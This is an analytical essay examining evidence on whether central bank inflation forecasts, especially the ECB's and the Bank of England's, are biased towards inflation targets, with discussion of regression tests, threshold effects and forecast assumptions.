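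An economist who publishes a 2% forecast and truly expects 2% may still fall short of the definition of objectivity given at the start, which also requires forecasters to state their assumptions. The Bank lists interest rates, government budgets, exchange rates and energy prices as the standard assumptions behind its forecast, but not the public's faith in the target, which COMPASS took for granted. A reader who sees 2% two years ahead will reasonably think that economists concluded from the evidence that inflation would return to target, when the model partly assumed it. If investors then treat the forecast as a sign that the Bank is credible, their reasoning is circular, because the model already assumed that credibility.

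Defenders can fairly reply that every model needs some long-run value for inflation and that 2% is the obvious choice. This argument is stronger for a forecast ten years ahead than for one two years ahead, which depends mainly on how quickly inflation returns to target. The target provides no information about that speed.

Forecasters may also keep assuming that expectations are anchored because it is convenient. They can change their view of energy prices without embarrassment, but dropping this assumption means admitting that the public may doubt the bank. Kanngiesser and Willems suggest that the MPC may have "(unspoken) limits" on how far from target it will let a medium-term forecast go, for fear of unsettling expectations, but they don't test this. If such limits exist, sincere error is hard to distinguish from shading, because a committee could stay within the limits without deciding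 to mislead anyone.

A better test of these forecasters is how quickly they abandon an assumption that keeps failing. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that unpredictable shocks explain only some of the Bank's misses and that it also reacted too slowly. They show that a run of large and growing errors in the same direction contained enough information to estimate the new trend in inflation. The Bank did raise its wage forecasts and improve its treatment of energy, but in January 2026 it still listed inflation expectations and the link between wages and prices among the things it needed to model better.

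## Forecasts with and without an explicit target

If targets distort forecasts, whether because banks shade their forecasts or because they trust the target too much, the distortion should be greater at banks with an exact target than at banks with a loose aim or none. Researchers have compared both how close forecasts are to the target and how biased they are towards it. Only the bias is a fault, since a bank that controls inflation should forecast a figure near its target. Forecasts are biased towards the target when inflation tends to end up further from it than the bank forecast.

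### Fifteen central banks compared

In *Are central bank projections rational?* (2011), Rülke assembled 2,340 projections of inflation and economic growth from 15 central banks. They covered the current year and the next, and ran to the end of 2010. Ten of the banks had an inflation target: those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The other five, in Argentina, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, had a looser aim or none.

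Rülke ran the standard regression of outcomes on forecasts 58 times, for different banks, variables and horizons. He rejected unbiasedness at the 10% level in 16 cases, while chance alone would produce about six. As critics would expect, 13 of the 16 were for inflation and only three were for growth, which central banks do not target.

He also states that he found no systematic differences between banks with inflation targets and the others, but the paper contains no test of this. Sorting his inflation results by type of bank gives a mixed answer:

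| Inflation forecasts that failed at the 10% level | Banks with a target | Banks without |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of bias | 12 of 20 | 1 of 9 |
| Test against earlier private forecasts | 6 of 20 | 5 of 9 |

To test the banks' forecasts against private ones, Rülke used a poll of private economists taken about two weeks before each bank published its forecast. If a bank had already used all the information in the poll, the poll should not help predict the bank's errors. Banks without a target failed this test more often, so his statement may be fair overall, though he did not test it.

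The gap on the standard test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most banks contribute two results and the same shocks affect both. When each bank is counted once, seven of the ten with a target failed the test at least once, as did one of the other five, the ECB. If targets made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

The failures don't look like a pull towards the target, either. As the first section showed, a bank that pulls its forecasts halfway to target gets a slope above 1. In the twelve failures by banks with a target, every slope was below 1, and seven were below 0.5. When these banks forecast unusually high inflation, inflation tended to come in lower than forecast, so their forecasts had moved too much rather than too little. Some of the lowest slopes, such as −0.02 for Brazil's next-year forecasts, are so imprecise that they are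 weak evidence either way. The Bank of England is the only targeting bank with slopes above 1 at both horizons (1.17 and 1.51), and neither is distinguishable from 1.

### Forecasts made for the people who vote

Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, find that inflation forecasts made for the committees that set interest rates in inflation-targeting countries may be biased towards the target. They find no clear evidence of such a bias in other inflation forecasts.

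This comes closer to the complaint than Rülke's results do, because it concerns the direction of the bias. It also suggests that a target does not affect every forecaster equally. Forecasts that feed into an interest-rate decision seem to be biased, and the people who prepare them have a reason to think about how the committee will react. The other forecasts may also have been biased, even though there is no clear evidence of it.

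Honest overconfidence in the bank's power to control inflation could explain a lean towards the target, since the bank's economists may be more prone to it than other forecasters. Forecasts made for a committee also often assume interest rates that the committee then changes, but that can't explain the lean. Suppose the staff forecast 3% inflation on unchanged rates, the committee raises rates, and inflation comes in at 2.5%. The forecast was then further from the 2% target than the outcome, which is the opposite error.

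Charemza and Ladley's own explanation is that somebody may manipulate the forecasts, and they built a model to study the effects. In the model, committee members receive forecasts and vote each period to raise, cut or hold the interest rate. Voting by itself makes inflation more persistent and more volatile. When expected inflation is near the target, altering the forecast lowers the chance of hitting the target and makes inflation still more persistent, even if whoever altered it meant well.

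Charemza (2020), in *Central banks’ voting contest*, sets out a modified version of the model in more detail. Each member votes for a rise if the forecast he or she receives is above an upper threshold, for a cut if it is below a lower threshold, and otherwise for no change. A rise shifts future inflation down by a fixed amount, and a cut shifts it up. With nothing but these rules, a simplified example shows how a well-meant alteration can do harm. Suppose that the target is 2%, that members act when the forecast is outside a band from 1.6% to 2.4%, and that each rise lowers inflation by a quarter of a point:

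| Best estimate | Forecast moved halfway to target | Vote on the best estimate | Vote on the altered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 2.3% | Raise, so inflation is 2.35% | No change, so inflation is 2.6% |
| 4% | 3% | Raise, so inflation is 3.75% | Raise, so inflation is 3.75% |

When inflation is far above target, the altered forecast still justifies raising interest rates, so the alteration does no harm. When inflation is close to target, the committee concludes from the altered forecast that inflation is no longer a problem. This example fits the finding that alterations do harm when expected inflation is close to the target. An earlier version of the work, Charemza and Ladley's *MPC Voting, Forecasting and Inflation* (2012), reported the harm without limiting it to such cases.

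Members can learn to correct for altered forecasts. If they notice that forecasts of 2.3% tend to precede inflation of 2.6%, they can add the difference back, and Charemza and Ladley find that such learning reduces the damage. It would work best when staff alter the forecast consistently, because alterations made only at certain times are harder to correct for.

In the later paper, Charemza simulated the voting rules of six central banks 250,000 times per period, varying how similar the members' forecasts were. Under most of the rules, the committee kept inflation in its target band less often when the forecasts were more alike. The simulated forecasts are random draws, so they are no more accurate when they agree, and members who agree on a wrong forecast vote for the same wrong decision. A distorted staff forecast would have a similar effect in a real committee, because it would move every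 member's view in the same direction and the errors would not cancel out in the vote.

These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that banks bias forecasts to influence the public. In Parra-Polania's model, a false forecast helps the bank because firms believe it but the bank does not. In Charemza and Ladley's model, the forecast misleads the bank's own committee and leaves the bank worse off. A bank could get the benefit without the harm only by giving its committee an accurate forecast and the public a different one, which would be hard to keep secret. The bias that Charemza and Ladley report therefore seems more likely to be an unintended habit of the staff than a strategy of the bank.

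### Three large banks with more and less precise targets

The Bank of England has had an exact target since 1997, the ECB's aim was vague until 2021, and the Fed moved from no stated number to an exact one in 2012. Goodhart and Pradhan tabulate the two-year inflation forecasts of all three. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Forecasts made | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
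| From the start of targeting to autumn 2008 | 2.01 | 1.74 | 1.9 |
| Late 2008 to 2010 | 1.18 | 1.46 | 1.2 |
| 2011 to 2019 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.9 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 2.15 | 1.8 | about 2.1 |

In ordinary times, the Bank of England's average forecast was within a hundredth of a percentage point of its target. The ECB's average was lower and drifted away from 2% after the financial crisis. Goodhart and Pradhan think that a forecast of 1.74% fits the aim of "below, but close to, 2%", while 1.6% hardly does. They suggest that the lack of an exact target may have given the ECB's forecasters more freedom.

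This is the best support in the data for the idea that an explicit target keeps forecasts from moving, but other evidence counts against it. During the financial crisis, the Bank of England, which had the exact target, moved its forecasts furthest from target. It cut its average two-year forecast by 0.83 points, compared with 0.28 for the ECB.

Even after the ECB adopted an exact target in July 2021, its forecasts rose steadily, especially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and were above 3% by the end of 2022. The Bank of England's and the Fed's forecasts hardly moved for most of that time, even though actual inflation swung widely in all three economies.

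It is also hard to say how far the ECB's forecasts were from its target, because nobody outside the bank knew the exact target. If it was 1.9%, the average forecast before the crisis was 0.16 points too low. If it was 1.8%, close to the point where Granziera and colleagues find that the ECB's errors change direction, the gap was a trivial 0.06 points.

Averages can also make a bank look more fixed on its target than it was. The Bank of England's forecasts for 2011 to 2019 averaged 2.00%, but they were below 2% from early 2011 until early 2013 and never below it after early 2015. They also varied more than before 2008, although the target was the same. In early 2011, when British inflation was 3.6%, the Bank forecast that it would be below 2% two years later. The Bank was not simply writing down its target in that forecast, though it may have overrated its power to bring inflation down.

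### What happened at the Fed after 2012

The Fed's forecasts can be compared before and after it announced a numerical inflation target. From 2003 to 2008, when outsiders had to guess its goal, its two-year inflation forecasts averaged 1.9% but varied widely, starting as low as 1.1% in spring 2003 and staying above 2% throughout 2005 and 2006. From 2011 to 2019 they also averaged 1.9% but clustered much more tightly near 2%, and from 2020 they clustered more tightly still.

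The forecasts also differ in index and source. Goodhart and Pradhan's figures for 2003 to 2008 are forecasts of the consumer price index, while the later ones are for the PCE index that the Fed targets. The figures up to 2017 are staff forecasts, and the later ones come from the officials' published projections. Those projections assume the policy each official considers appropriate, which makes a figure of 2% likely. The extreme bunching after 2020 may therefore reflect the change of source as much as any change at the Fed.

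The staff forecasts alone are a fairer comparison, and they do bunch more tightly. But the forecasts below 2% all came from early in the 2011–2019 period, and those slightly above it came from later, especially 2018. That looks more like a gradual return to normal after the financial crisis than a jump in January 2012.

Bunching does not seem to have affected the forecasts' accuracy. The Fed's two-year forecasts missed by an average of 0.67 percentage points between 1984 and early 2003, when it had no target and its forecasts varied a good deal. They missed by 1.44 points from 2003 to 2008, and by 0.68 from 2011 to 2019, when the forecasts hardly varied.

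Steil and Schuster look only at the officials' projections. In August 2026 they reported that the median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are always almost exactly 2%. They call such a projection "a declaration of where policymakers wish to take it" and describe projections beyond one year as "virtually devoid of predictive content". They say that the public at best learns that officials are still committed to 2%, and that at worst the projections hide how uncertain inflation is and how officials would act if stable prices and full employment conflicted.

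The first part of this is hard to dispute, but a lack of predictive content does not show that officials forecast what they hoped for, because the forecasts of a bank with excellent control over inflation would also lack it.

Under the Fed's definition, a forecast differs less from a wish than Steil and Schuster suggest. Officials who believe that the policy they think best would bring inflation to 2% within three years should write 2%. This is an honest estimate conditional on that policy, but it conveys almost no information because the officials choose the policy that makes it true. Calling the figure meaningless is therefore more accurate for the third year, when any reasonable policy has had time to work, than for the first or second.

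Their point about conflict with employment is weaker, because readers can learn something about that conflict from how quickly projections return to 2%. When the median projection doesn't reach 2% until 2028, as in June 2026, most officials must think a faster return is impossible or too harmful, though a reader cannot tell which.

Steil and Schuster are most persuasive about how the projections are presented. In 2020, officials submitted projections of inflation close to 2% for a time when it turned out to be above 6%. Most readers took these for predictions and were badly served by them, whether or not the officials had followed their instructions.

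### A bank whose target changed

Unlike the large economies, South Korea has changed its published inflation target. The target was 3%, or a range centred on 3%, for most of the years from 1999 to 2015, and has been 2% since 2016. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025), Seong and Lee study the forecasts the central bank has published since 1999. They argue that because inflation is the goal of policy, policy considerations may influence the forecasts and make them less objective.

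Across all forecasts, Seong and Lee could not reject an average error of zero, at the 5% level, at any horizon from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. They then split the forecasts by whether inflation was above or below target when the bank made them. On average, forecasts one, two and three quarters ahead were too high when inflation was below target, and forecasts one and three quarters ahead were too low when it was above. The bank overpredicted inflation in 2013–2016 and 2019–2020, and underpredicted it in 2021–2022.

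The errors, which cancelled out in the overall average, are what one would expect if forecasts leaned towards the target. But the pattern disappears four quarters ahead, where a target should influence the forecast more than it does at one quarter. Seong and Lee had only 26 forecasts at that horizon, so they might have missed a moderate bias.

The way they divide the forecasts probably exaggerates the effect. They classify each forecast by inflation over the whole quarter in which the bank published it. For example, they classify a February 2021 forecast of inflation in the first half of that year by first-quarter inflation, which makes up half of the outcome and was not yet known. A jump in food prices in March would have made the forecast too low and could also have moved the quarter into the "above target" group. Honest forecasts would then have shown some of the same pattern. Classifying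 forecasts by the latest inflation figure the bank had seen would avoid this problem.

Seong and Lee report that the bank's forecasts of growth and unemployment, for which it has no target, do not show a bias similar to the one in its inflation forecasts. But they split only the inflation forecasts by the state of the economy, since the other two have no obvious dividing line, so the comparison is between different tests. On the test without the split, it was the growth forecasts that failed. Three quarters ahead, they were too high by half a percentage point on average.

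New Zealand, like Korea before 2016, has had a target range instead of a single number. The country's central bank reports in *The Reserve Bank's forecasting performance* that the range was 0 to 3% for most of the period it examined, which began in 1994. Inflation averaged 2%, and the bank's medium-term forecasts were too low on average. The forecasters may have expected inflation to return to 1.5%, the middle of the range, when it settled somewhat higher. The errors are equally consistent with forecasters overestimating the effect of their interest rates.

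A more direct approach is to ask statistically how much of a forecast comes from the target. Argiri, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the inflation forecasting performance of the European Central Bank*, the Fed and the Bank of England, find that the three banks' inflation forecasts were largely unbiased at very short horizons and got worse at longer ones. According to Seong and Lee, they also regressed the forecasts on the target and on what inflation turned out to be:

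forecast = a + b × target + c × outcome + e

They concluded that the target was the main influence on medium-term forecasts.

A large weight on the target and a small weight on the eventual outcome show that the target matters to the forecast, but not that the forecast is biased. An honest forecaster at a competent bank would produce the same pattern, because nobody can foresee the shocks that will push inflation away from the target two years later. When a bank's target never changes, the regression also cannot separate the weight on the target, b, from the constant, a. Separating them requires targets that change over time or differ between banks.

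### Why these comparisons can't isolate the target

Central banks with and without inflation targets are hard to compare because governments choose whether to adopt targets, whereas an ideal experiment would assign them at random. Governments have usually adopted targets after something went wrong. New Zealand did so after years of inflation above 10%, and Britain after it was forced out of the European exchange-rate mechanism. Korea adopted a target at the end of 1997, in the middle of a financial crisis. Its first target was 9%, plus or minus one percentage point, and it cut this to 3% the following year.

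A bank in that position has to forecast inflation under a policy it has never run. Its early errors will be large, and they may lean in one direction simply because the public takes time to believe in the policy. Anyone comparing it with Switzerland or the United States, where inflation was already low, would blame the target for problems that led to its adoption.

Forecasts can also influence the target. Between 2000 and 2003, Korea set a new target every year. If the authorities chose targets they thought achievable, they must have had a forecast in mind, so the forecast and the target would have been close from the start. The cut to 2% in 2016 followed several years in which inflation was below target and the bank's forecasts were too high. Forecasts made after the cut were bound to be lower, both because the target was lower and because the bank had seen lower inflation.

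Inflation also fell nearly everywhere from the 1980s, in countries with and without a target. The Fed's staff forecast inflation of around 4% in the mid-1980s and about 2% by the start of the 2000s, and actual inflation fell by about as much. This was before 2003, the earliest date at which Goodhart and Pradhan think the Fed was aiming at a fixed number. In most rich countries, a forecaster who knew only the recent average would have ended up close to 2% in the 2000s. Forecasts were closer to 2% in the 2010s, after banks had adopted targets, than in the 1980s, but much the same would have happened without targets.

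Some central banks are hard to classify as having or lacking a target. The Fed's target dates from 2003 or 2012, depending on whether an unstated aim counts. The ECB publicly aimed for inflation just under 2%, so it is debatable whether it belongs among the banks without a target, as the count from Rülke's results has it. If the ECB is counted as having a target, the banks without one have no failures on his standard test, and the gap between the groups widens. On his test against private forecasts, the same change narrows the gap.

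Differences in which forecasts get published create a further selection problem. Banks with a target publish forecasts partly to explain how they will hit it, while a bank without one can more easily withhold an awkward forecast. Rülke's sample has 62 next-year inflation forecasts from Sweden and 17 from Japan. If banks without targets tend to start publishing when inflation is calm and forecasts look respectable, their record will overstate how well they forecast.

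There are also very few independent cases. Rülke's study covers fifteen central banks, and Goodhart and Pradhan's covers three large ones that went through the same shocks. Because two-year forecast errors overlap, the 38 forecasts the Bank of England made between 2011 and 2019 amount to roughly five independent observations, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The most promising evidence would come from a bank that changed its target for reasons unrelated to the outlook and kept the same staff and models. Researchers could then check whether its two-year forecasts moved by more than its policy did. The Bank of England came close at the end of 2003, when it replaced a 2.5% target for one price index with a 2% target for another. But the old index tended to run about half a point higher than the new one, so the real goal stayed roughly the same and the forecasts had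 no reason to move. The ECB made a real but small change when it adopted an exact 2% target in July 2021. Within a year, euro area inflation had reached 8%, and nobody can separate the effect of the new wording on the ECB's forecasts from the effect of the surge.

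## The ECB's projections when inflation is above its aim

The ECB is the most closely studied case of forecasts that may be biased towards a central bank's aim. Granziera and colleagues (*Journal of Forecasting*, 2025) found that the ECB's projections were too low when inflation was already high, although a standard test finds no bias overall. The ECB published only calendar-year figures until 2017, but the researchers had access to its confidential quarterly projections.

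### How opposite errors cancel

A bias that changes with the level of inflation can average out to zero even if high and low inflation are not equally common. Suppose a bank makes 60 forecasts when inflation is high, which are 0.2 percentage points too low on average, and 40 when inflation is low, which are 0.3 points too high on average. The average error is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.

Sorting the forecasts by the level of inflation when the bank made them reveals both biases, but someone has to decide where high inflation begins. That was a real problem for the ECB, whose aim was vague until 2021. A threshold regression lets the data choose the dividing line:

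error = μ + θ × D + e

Here D is 1 if inflation was at or above a threshold γ on the forecast date, and 0 otherwise. The average error is therefore μ when inflation is low and μ + θ when it is high. If forecasts were pulled towards the target from both sides, μ would be negative and μ + θ positive. Granziera and colleagues estimated γ separately for each horizon by trying many values and keeping the one that separated the errors best. They used a test that Florens Odendahl, Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan published in 2023.

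They measured inflation on the forecast date as the average of the previous quarter's rate and the rate in the first month of the current quarter, which is roughly what ECB staff knew at the time. This avoids the weakness in the Korean study, which sorted forecasts partly by inflation that had not yet happened.

Sorting the projections by inflation at the time of the outcome would be worse still. Inflation that ends up high has usually exceeded the forecast, so even an unbiased forecaster would look biased. When Granziera and colleagues sorted the ECB's projections this way, the underprediction four quarters ahead doubled, from 0.37 to 0.75 percentage points. *The bias of the ECB's inflation projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2024), a short summary of their work, describes this as a stronger bias, but unbiased forecasts would show an increase too.

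### The projections from 1999 to 2023

The data cover projections for the current quarter and up to eight quarters ahead, from the start of 1999 to the end of 2023. Granziera and colleagues dropped errors above 1 point at one and two quarters ahead, above 1.5 points at three to five quarters, and above 1.75 points beyond that. This removes the largest errors from the financial crisis, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, so the results describe fairly normal times.

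The estimated threshold was 1.8% at every horizon from one to four quarters ahead, and 58% of the observations were above it. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Inflation below 1.8% | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Inflation 1.8% or higher | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

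If the ECB forecast 2% inflation for a year ahead when inflation was high, its record suggests that the best guess was nearly 2.4%. The difference in bias between forecasts made with inflation above and below the threshold is statistically significant one to four quarters ahead, but not five. The bias below the threshold is small and never significant.

The errors in opposite directions therefore cancelled only slightly. Most of the bias is on one side, and the average error is positive at every horizon from one quarter on. The simple test missed the bias mainly because the errors are noisy. When Granziera and colleagues pooled the horizons up to five quarters, the average underprediction of 0.10 points was significant without any split.

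The projections may have been too low partly because the ECB usually projected that inflation would be close to 1.8% within a year and stay there, wherever it started. But when inflation started high, the median projection fell slightly below 1.8% from three quarters ahead. A pull towards 1.8% cannot take a forecast below 1.8%, so something else must have contributed. One possibility is the oil price assumption, which the ECB takes from futures markets. If futures prices imply that oil will fall after a price spike, the projection will show falling energy prices holding down inflation for a while.

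### Errors in the ECB's assumptions

A forecast can be wrong because its assumptions were wrong. The ECB takes oil prices from futures markets and assumes that the exchange rate will stay where it is. In 2006, it switched from assuming constant short-term interest rates to using the path that markets expect.

*The Bias and Efficiency of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2021), an earlier version of the study with data ending in 2019, measured the errors in these assumptions. Interest rates two years ahead turned out 0.66 percentage points lower than assumed, on average. The oil assumption was unbiased overall, but when inflation was high, oil prices rose somewhat more than assumed over the next quarter or two. When inflation was above 1.8%, the euro was about five US cents stronger a year later than assumed, and when it was below, the euro was about four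 cents weaker.

The exchange-rate errors can't explain the bias. A stronger euro makes imports cheaper, so when inflation had started high, it should have come in below the forecast, but it came in above.

In the later paper, Granziera and colleagues added the error in each assumption to the regression:

inflation error = a + b × assumption error + c × D + e

If a bad assumption had caused the bias, c would shrink towards zero once the regression allowed for it. Adding a and c gives the underprediction that remains when inflation is high and the assumption proves correct:

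| Allowing for errors in | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Interest rates | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Exchange rate | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Oil price | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Allowing for oil prices removes more than half of the bias in projections one quarter ahead, and the remaining bias is no longer significant. Four quarters ahead, it removes only about a fifth.

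The sample is too small for this test to include all three assumptions at once, so several modest effects could add up. The result for interest rates is also hard to interpret. Inflation tended to exceed the forecast when rates exceeded the assumed path, presumably because the ECB raises rates when inflation surprises it. The regression therefore reflects the ECB's response to inflation as well as the effect of interest rates. Rerunning the ECB's models with the interest rates that actually occurred would be better, but Granziera and colleagues did not have the models.

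### What simple models would have forecast

The forecasting models might also be at fault, if they make inflation return to its average too quickly. To check, Granziera and colleagues produced their own forecasts for the same dates, using only data available at the time. They used a random walk and an autoregression, as Kanngiesser and Willems did for the Bank of England. They also tried an autoregression that includes the ECB's assumptions, and a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which forecasts output, interest rates and inflation together. Finally, they tested a forecast of 1.8% at all times. These are the average errors four quarters ahead:

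| Forecast | Inflation below 1.8% | Inflation 1.8% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ECB | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Random walk | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| Autoregression | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Autoregression with assumptions | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| BVAR | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Always 1.8% | −0.18 | 0.21 |

Whereas the ECB forecast too little inflation when it was high, the random walk and both autoregressions forecast too much, because they predicted that high inflation would last longer than it did. So inflation did tend to return towards its average, but more slowly than the ECB expected.

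The BVAR, however, underpredicted inflation above the threshold, with errors close to the ECB's at every horizon from one to five quarters. Granziera and colleagues write that it overpredicted inflation, and count it among the models that can't explain the ECB's bias. But they define the error as the outcome minus the forecast, so the BVAR's positive errors mean that it underpredicted. The match with the ECB is only partial, because the BVAR also underpredicted when inflation was low, and its pattern is less regular when they estimate a separate threshold for it. Still, a statistical model with no target in it produced much of the underprediction, which weakens the case that the ECB's came from a special attachment to its aim.

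The constant forecast of 1.8% was wrong in the same directions as the ECB's projections. Its bias was largest for the current quarter and shrank with the horizon, because it used no information about current inflation. The ECB's bias was near zero for the current quarter and grew as the horizon lengthened to a year, as one would expect from a forecaster who uses the latest data well and then relies on inflation returning to the ECB's aim. When inflation was high, the ECB's projections for four quarters ahead underpredicted it by more than the constant forecast did, because they were often below 1.8%.

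The remaining input to the projections is expert judgement, which nobody outside the ECB can observe separately. Granziera and colleagues also did not have the ECB's larger economic models, which may assume, as the Bank of England's COMPASS does, that the public's expectations stay at the target. Either the judgement or the models could have produced the bias. Granziera and colleagues suggest that the ECB may have been trying to steer expectations, but they do not claim to have identified the cause.

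### How fragile the result is

The evidence is weaker than the figure of 1.8% suggests. The gap in forecast errors between high and low inflation is significant at the 5% level only at two quarters ahead, and only at the 10% level at one, three and four quarters. Pooling the horizons gives much stronger results, but the pooled forecasts share the same shocks, so pooling adds less information than it appears to. Whether inflation is high or low explains no more than about 6% of the variation in the errors.

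A search for the best dividing line will find some split even in purely random errors, and the paper's significance levels don't appear to allow for that. The 2021 version is reassuring because it took the 1.8% dividing line from earlier research instead of searching for it, and still found an almost identical underprediction of 0.37 points four quarters ahead.

The choice of threshold is more worrying. The results hardly change with a threshold of 1.7% or 1.75%. At 1.85%, the four-quarter-ahead gap between the two groups falls from 0.46 points to 0.17, and at 1.9% it falls to 0.07. Neither gap is close to statistically significant. Granziera and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the threshold rather than impose it.

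A less favourable conclusion is possible. Moving the line between high and low inflation from 1.8% to 1.85% affects only forecasts made when inflation was between those rates, so a few of these must have turned out far too low. But a pull towards 1.8% should be strongest when inflation is far from 1.8% and almost absent when it is 1.82%, so the large errors must have come from later shocks. Without these forecasts in the high-inflation group, the ECB still underpredicted by 0.26 points when inflation was high, but it also underpredicted by 0.09 points when inflation was low.

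The choice of which errors to exclude also matters. In early 2020, when euro area inflation was well below 1.8%, the ECB's forecast for early 2022 was more than four percentage points too low. A bias towards the target would have made it too high. Excluding such errors is reasonable, because nobody could have foreseen the shocks that caused them, but it also makes the pattern clearer.

The study's conclusions also changed between versions. The 2021 version reported that the ECB overpredicted inflation when it was below the bank's aim and underpredicted it when it was above. *The Bias and Efficiency of the ECB Inflation Projections* (Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, 2022), the first version to estimate the threshold, reported the same. The abstract of the final version mentions only the underprediction. The estimates barely changed, and the bias below the threshold was always under a tenth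 of a point, so the later version is only worded more cautiously.

Two of the 2021 results are missing from the final paper. The first is that the bias did not differ significantly between periods of growth and slumps. This fits poorly with Herbert's theory, which the final paper cites in support and which predicts different biases in recessions and booms. The second is that the ECB revised its forecasts too little. Three quarters ahead, when inflation was high, the outcome was typically about 0.3 points above the forecast if staff had left the forecast unchanged, and nearly 0.6 points above it if they had just raised it by half a point. The link with revisions was significant only at this horizon, and only at the 10% level, but it offers another explanation for the bias. If the last forecast was near 1.8% and staff are slow to move away from it, they will underpredict high inflation even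 if they ignore the target.

### Two states or two eras

Other researchers have judged the same record more favourably. Kontogeorgos and Lambrias (2019), in *An Analysis of the Eurosystem/ECB Projections*, called the inflation projections optimal and rational, meaning roughly that the errors were unbiased and staff had used the available information well. The journal version, *Evaluating the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections* (2022), reaches the same conclusion for the full sample, but finds that the projections persistently underpredicted inflation before the financial crisis and overpredicted it after 2013, and that both biases were significant.

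These are largely the same errors that Granziera and colleagues sorted by the level of inflation. Most of the quarters with inflation below 1.8% came after the spring of 2013, and inflation was above 1.8% in most of the earlier quarters. Comparing high with low inflation is therefore close to comparing two periods, and anything else that changed between them could be responsible for the difference in errors. Oil prices, for example, climbed for much of the 2000s and collapsed in 2014. The hundred quarters of data amount to two long episodes and a few short ones, which is little evidence for a general rule.

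Argiri and colleagues find little bias at very short horizons. Granziera and colleagues similarly find none for the current quarter and only a tenth of a point one quarter ahead. The two studies disagree about longer horizons. Granziera and colleagues say that other studies attribute the ECB's bias to periods of crisis, but in their own analysis the bias remains after they remove the largest errors.

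The ECB's forecasts reflected the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 more slowly than they might have. In *Forecasting in turbulent times*, Giannellis, Hall and colleagues fitted a simple model to price changes from one quarter to the next. Annual inflation reacts late because it averages the latest quarter with the three before it, so their model followed the surge much more closely than the ECB's forecasts did. The comparison favours the model, though, because they fitted it to data that included the surge and, in their worked example, forecast only one quarter ahead.

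### The ECB's own account of its errors

ECB economists have come closest to running the test that outsiders could not. *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024) used the sensitivities in the bank's own models to estimate what staff would have projected if their assumptions had been correct. Besides interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices, it corrected for share prices, food prices, foreign demand and trading partners' export prices.

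Since 2012, knowing the actual oil price in advance would have cut the typical error in inflation projections four quarters ahead by 16%, and knowing the actual values of all the assumed variables would have cut it by 29%. Knowing the exchange rate would have changed it by about 1%. Page and Lambrias (2019), in *The performance of the Eurosystem/ECB staff macroeconomic projections since the financial crisis*, also pointed to unexpected movements in oil prices.

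Chahad and colleagues tested for bias using the average error in successive eight-year windows, so that errors from different periods could not cancel. Before any correction, they found bias at every horizon from two quarters ahead. After they corrected for all the assumptions, the bias disappeared at horizons of one to six quarters, which include all those where Granziera and colleagues had found bias.

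Chahad and colleagues provide the best evidence that the ECB's errors came from its assumptions and not from a pull towards its aim, but it has gaps. When they corrected only for the assumptions taken from markets, the bias remained at four quarters and beyond. The rest of the improvement came from correcting assumptions about variables such as foreign demand and export prices, some of which a bank's staff have to forecast themselves. If staff expected trading partners' prices to settle too soon, correcting that error removes part of the bias the test was meant to detect.

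The test's result also depends on small choices, as Granziera and colleagues' threshold does. With ten-year windows, the test finds no bias at any horizon, even before correction. Leaving out the projections made through December 2000 removes the bias up to four quarters ahead. Correcting for the exchange rate alone does the same, although that correction hardly affected accuracy after 2012.

The ECB also projects core inflation, which excludes energy and food, so those prices can't directly explain the errors in these projections. Chahad and colleagues find that staff consistently overestimated core inflation from 2013 to the first half of 2021, when inflation was low, and underestimated it during the high inflation that followed. The error in projections four quarters ahead changed sign only three times in the whole sample. They say this doesn't prove a consistent bias, because the errors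 go both ways, but a pull towards the target would cause this pattern. A slow response to change would too, and they do find that staff revised core forecasts too little.

In *Learning from misses*, a post on the ECB's blog, Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026) attribute the forecast errors mainly to supply shocks that staff underestimated. They classify a miss as demand-driven if growth and inflation were both above forecast or both below, and as supply-driven if one was above and the other below. For forecasts one year ahead, they count about 55 supply surprises and 45 demand surprises since 2000, excluding 2020.

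That is not much better than an even split, and the method can't show whether the projections are biased. Suppose energy prices jump, and staff know the size of the jump but wrongly expect its effect on inflation to fade within a year. Inflation will be above forecast and growth probably below, and the method will classify this as an underestimated supply shock, even though the error came from expecting the effect to fade too quickly.

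Since 2023, inflation has tended to be lower than the ECB projected. Bobasu and Pierluigi suggest that inflation has become more sensitive to weak demand, or that interest rates reduced it more than expected. Inflation was still above 2% for much of that time, so a pull towards the target should have made the projections too low. They tended to be too high, so the bias found before 2021 did not simply continue.

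The ECB's June projections now include a yearly review of its projection errors, in line with its 2025 strategy assessment. *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) reports that one-year-ahead inflation projections were very accurate in 2025, and that successive projections for that year's average were off by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Private forecasters did about as well. Energy makes up less than a tenth of the price index, but it accounted for around 60% of the short-term errors in 2025 and 70% in the first quarter of 2026.

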